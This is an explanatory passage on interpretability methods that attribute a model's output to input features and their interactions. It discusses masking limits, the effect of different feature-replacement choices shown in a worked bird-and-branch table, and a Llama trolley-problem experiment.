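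Random masks can also miss an interaction that matters in the full text. If the output depends on ten words being present together, only one mask in 1,024 keeps them all. An explanation that ignored the interaction would have almost the same R² but would be wrong about the original input. The Shapley indices give more weight to nearly complete inputs, but estimating them well requires masks that remove only a few features.

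Both papers partly address this by removing the features that each explanation ranks as most influential and measuring the change in output. Removing the features identified by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 per cent more than removing those identified by LASSO. Removing only a few features keeps the input closer to normal, although the experiments still replaced them with a masking symbol or something similar.

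Oh notes that drawing the missing features from examples that match the remaining ones keeps the combinations realistic but changes what is being measured. Suppose a network outputs 1 if an image contains a branch and 0 otherwise, and half of all images contain both a bird and a branch while the rest contain neither.

| Features kept | Replacement ignores what remains | Replacement matches what remains |
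|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bird | 0.5 | 1 |
| Branch | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed difference | 0 | −0.5 |

In the last column, keeping the bird brings back the branch, so the bird appears to affect the output and to interact with the branch, although the network ignores the bird. The first kind of replacement gives the correct answer but requires testing the network on birds without branches. Heidari and colleagues define both kinds. An interaction score is hard to interpret without knowing which one the experimenter used.

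A more direct check is to edit the input so that it remains ordinary text. Kang and colleagues gave a Llama model a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered correctly only 11.8 per cent of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which says that pulling the lever may cause physical strain, and found a strong interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Removing that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8 per cent, even though the sentence should have made the right answer easier to find. This supports the finding that the sentence misled the model, but it doesn't test the interaction among the three words.
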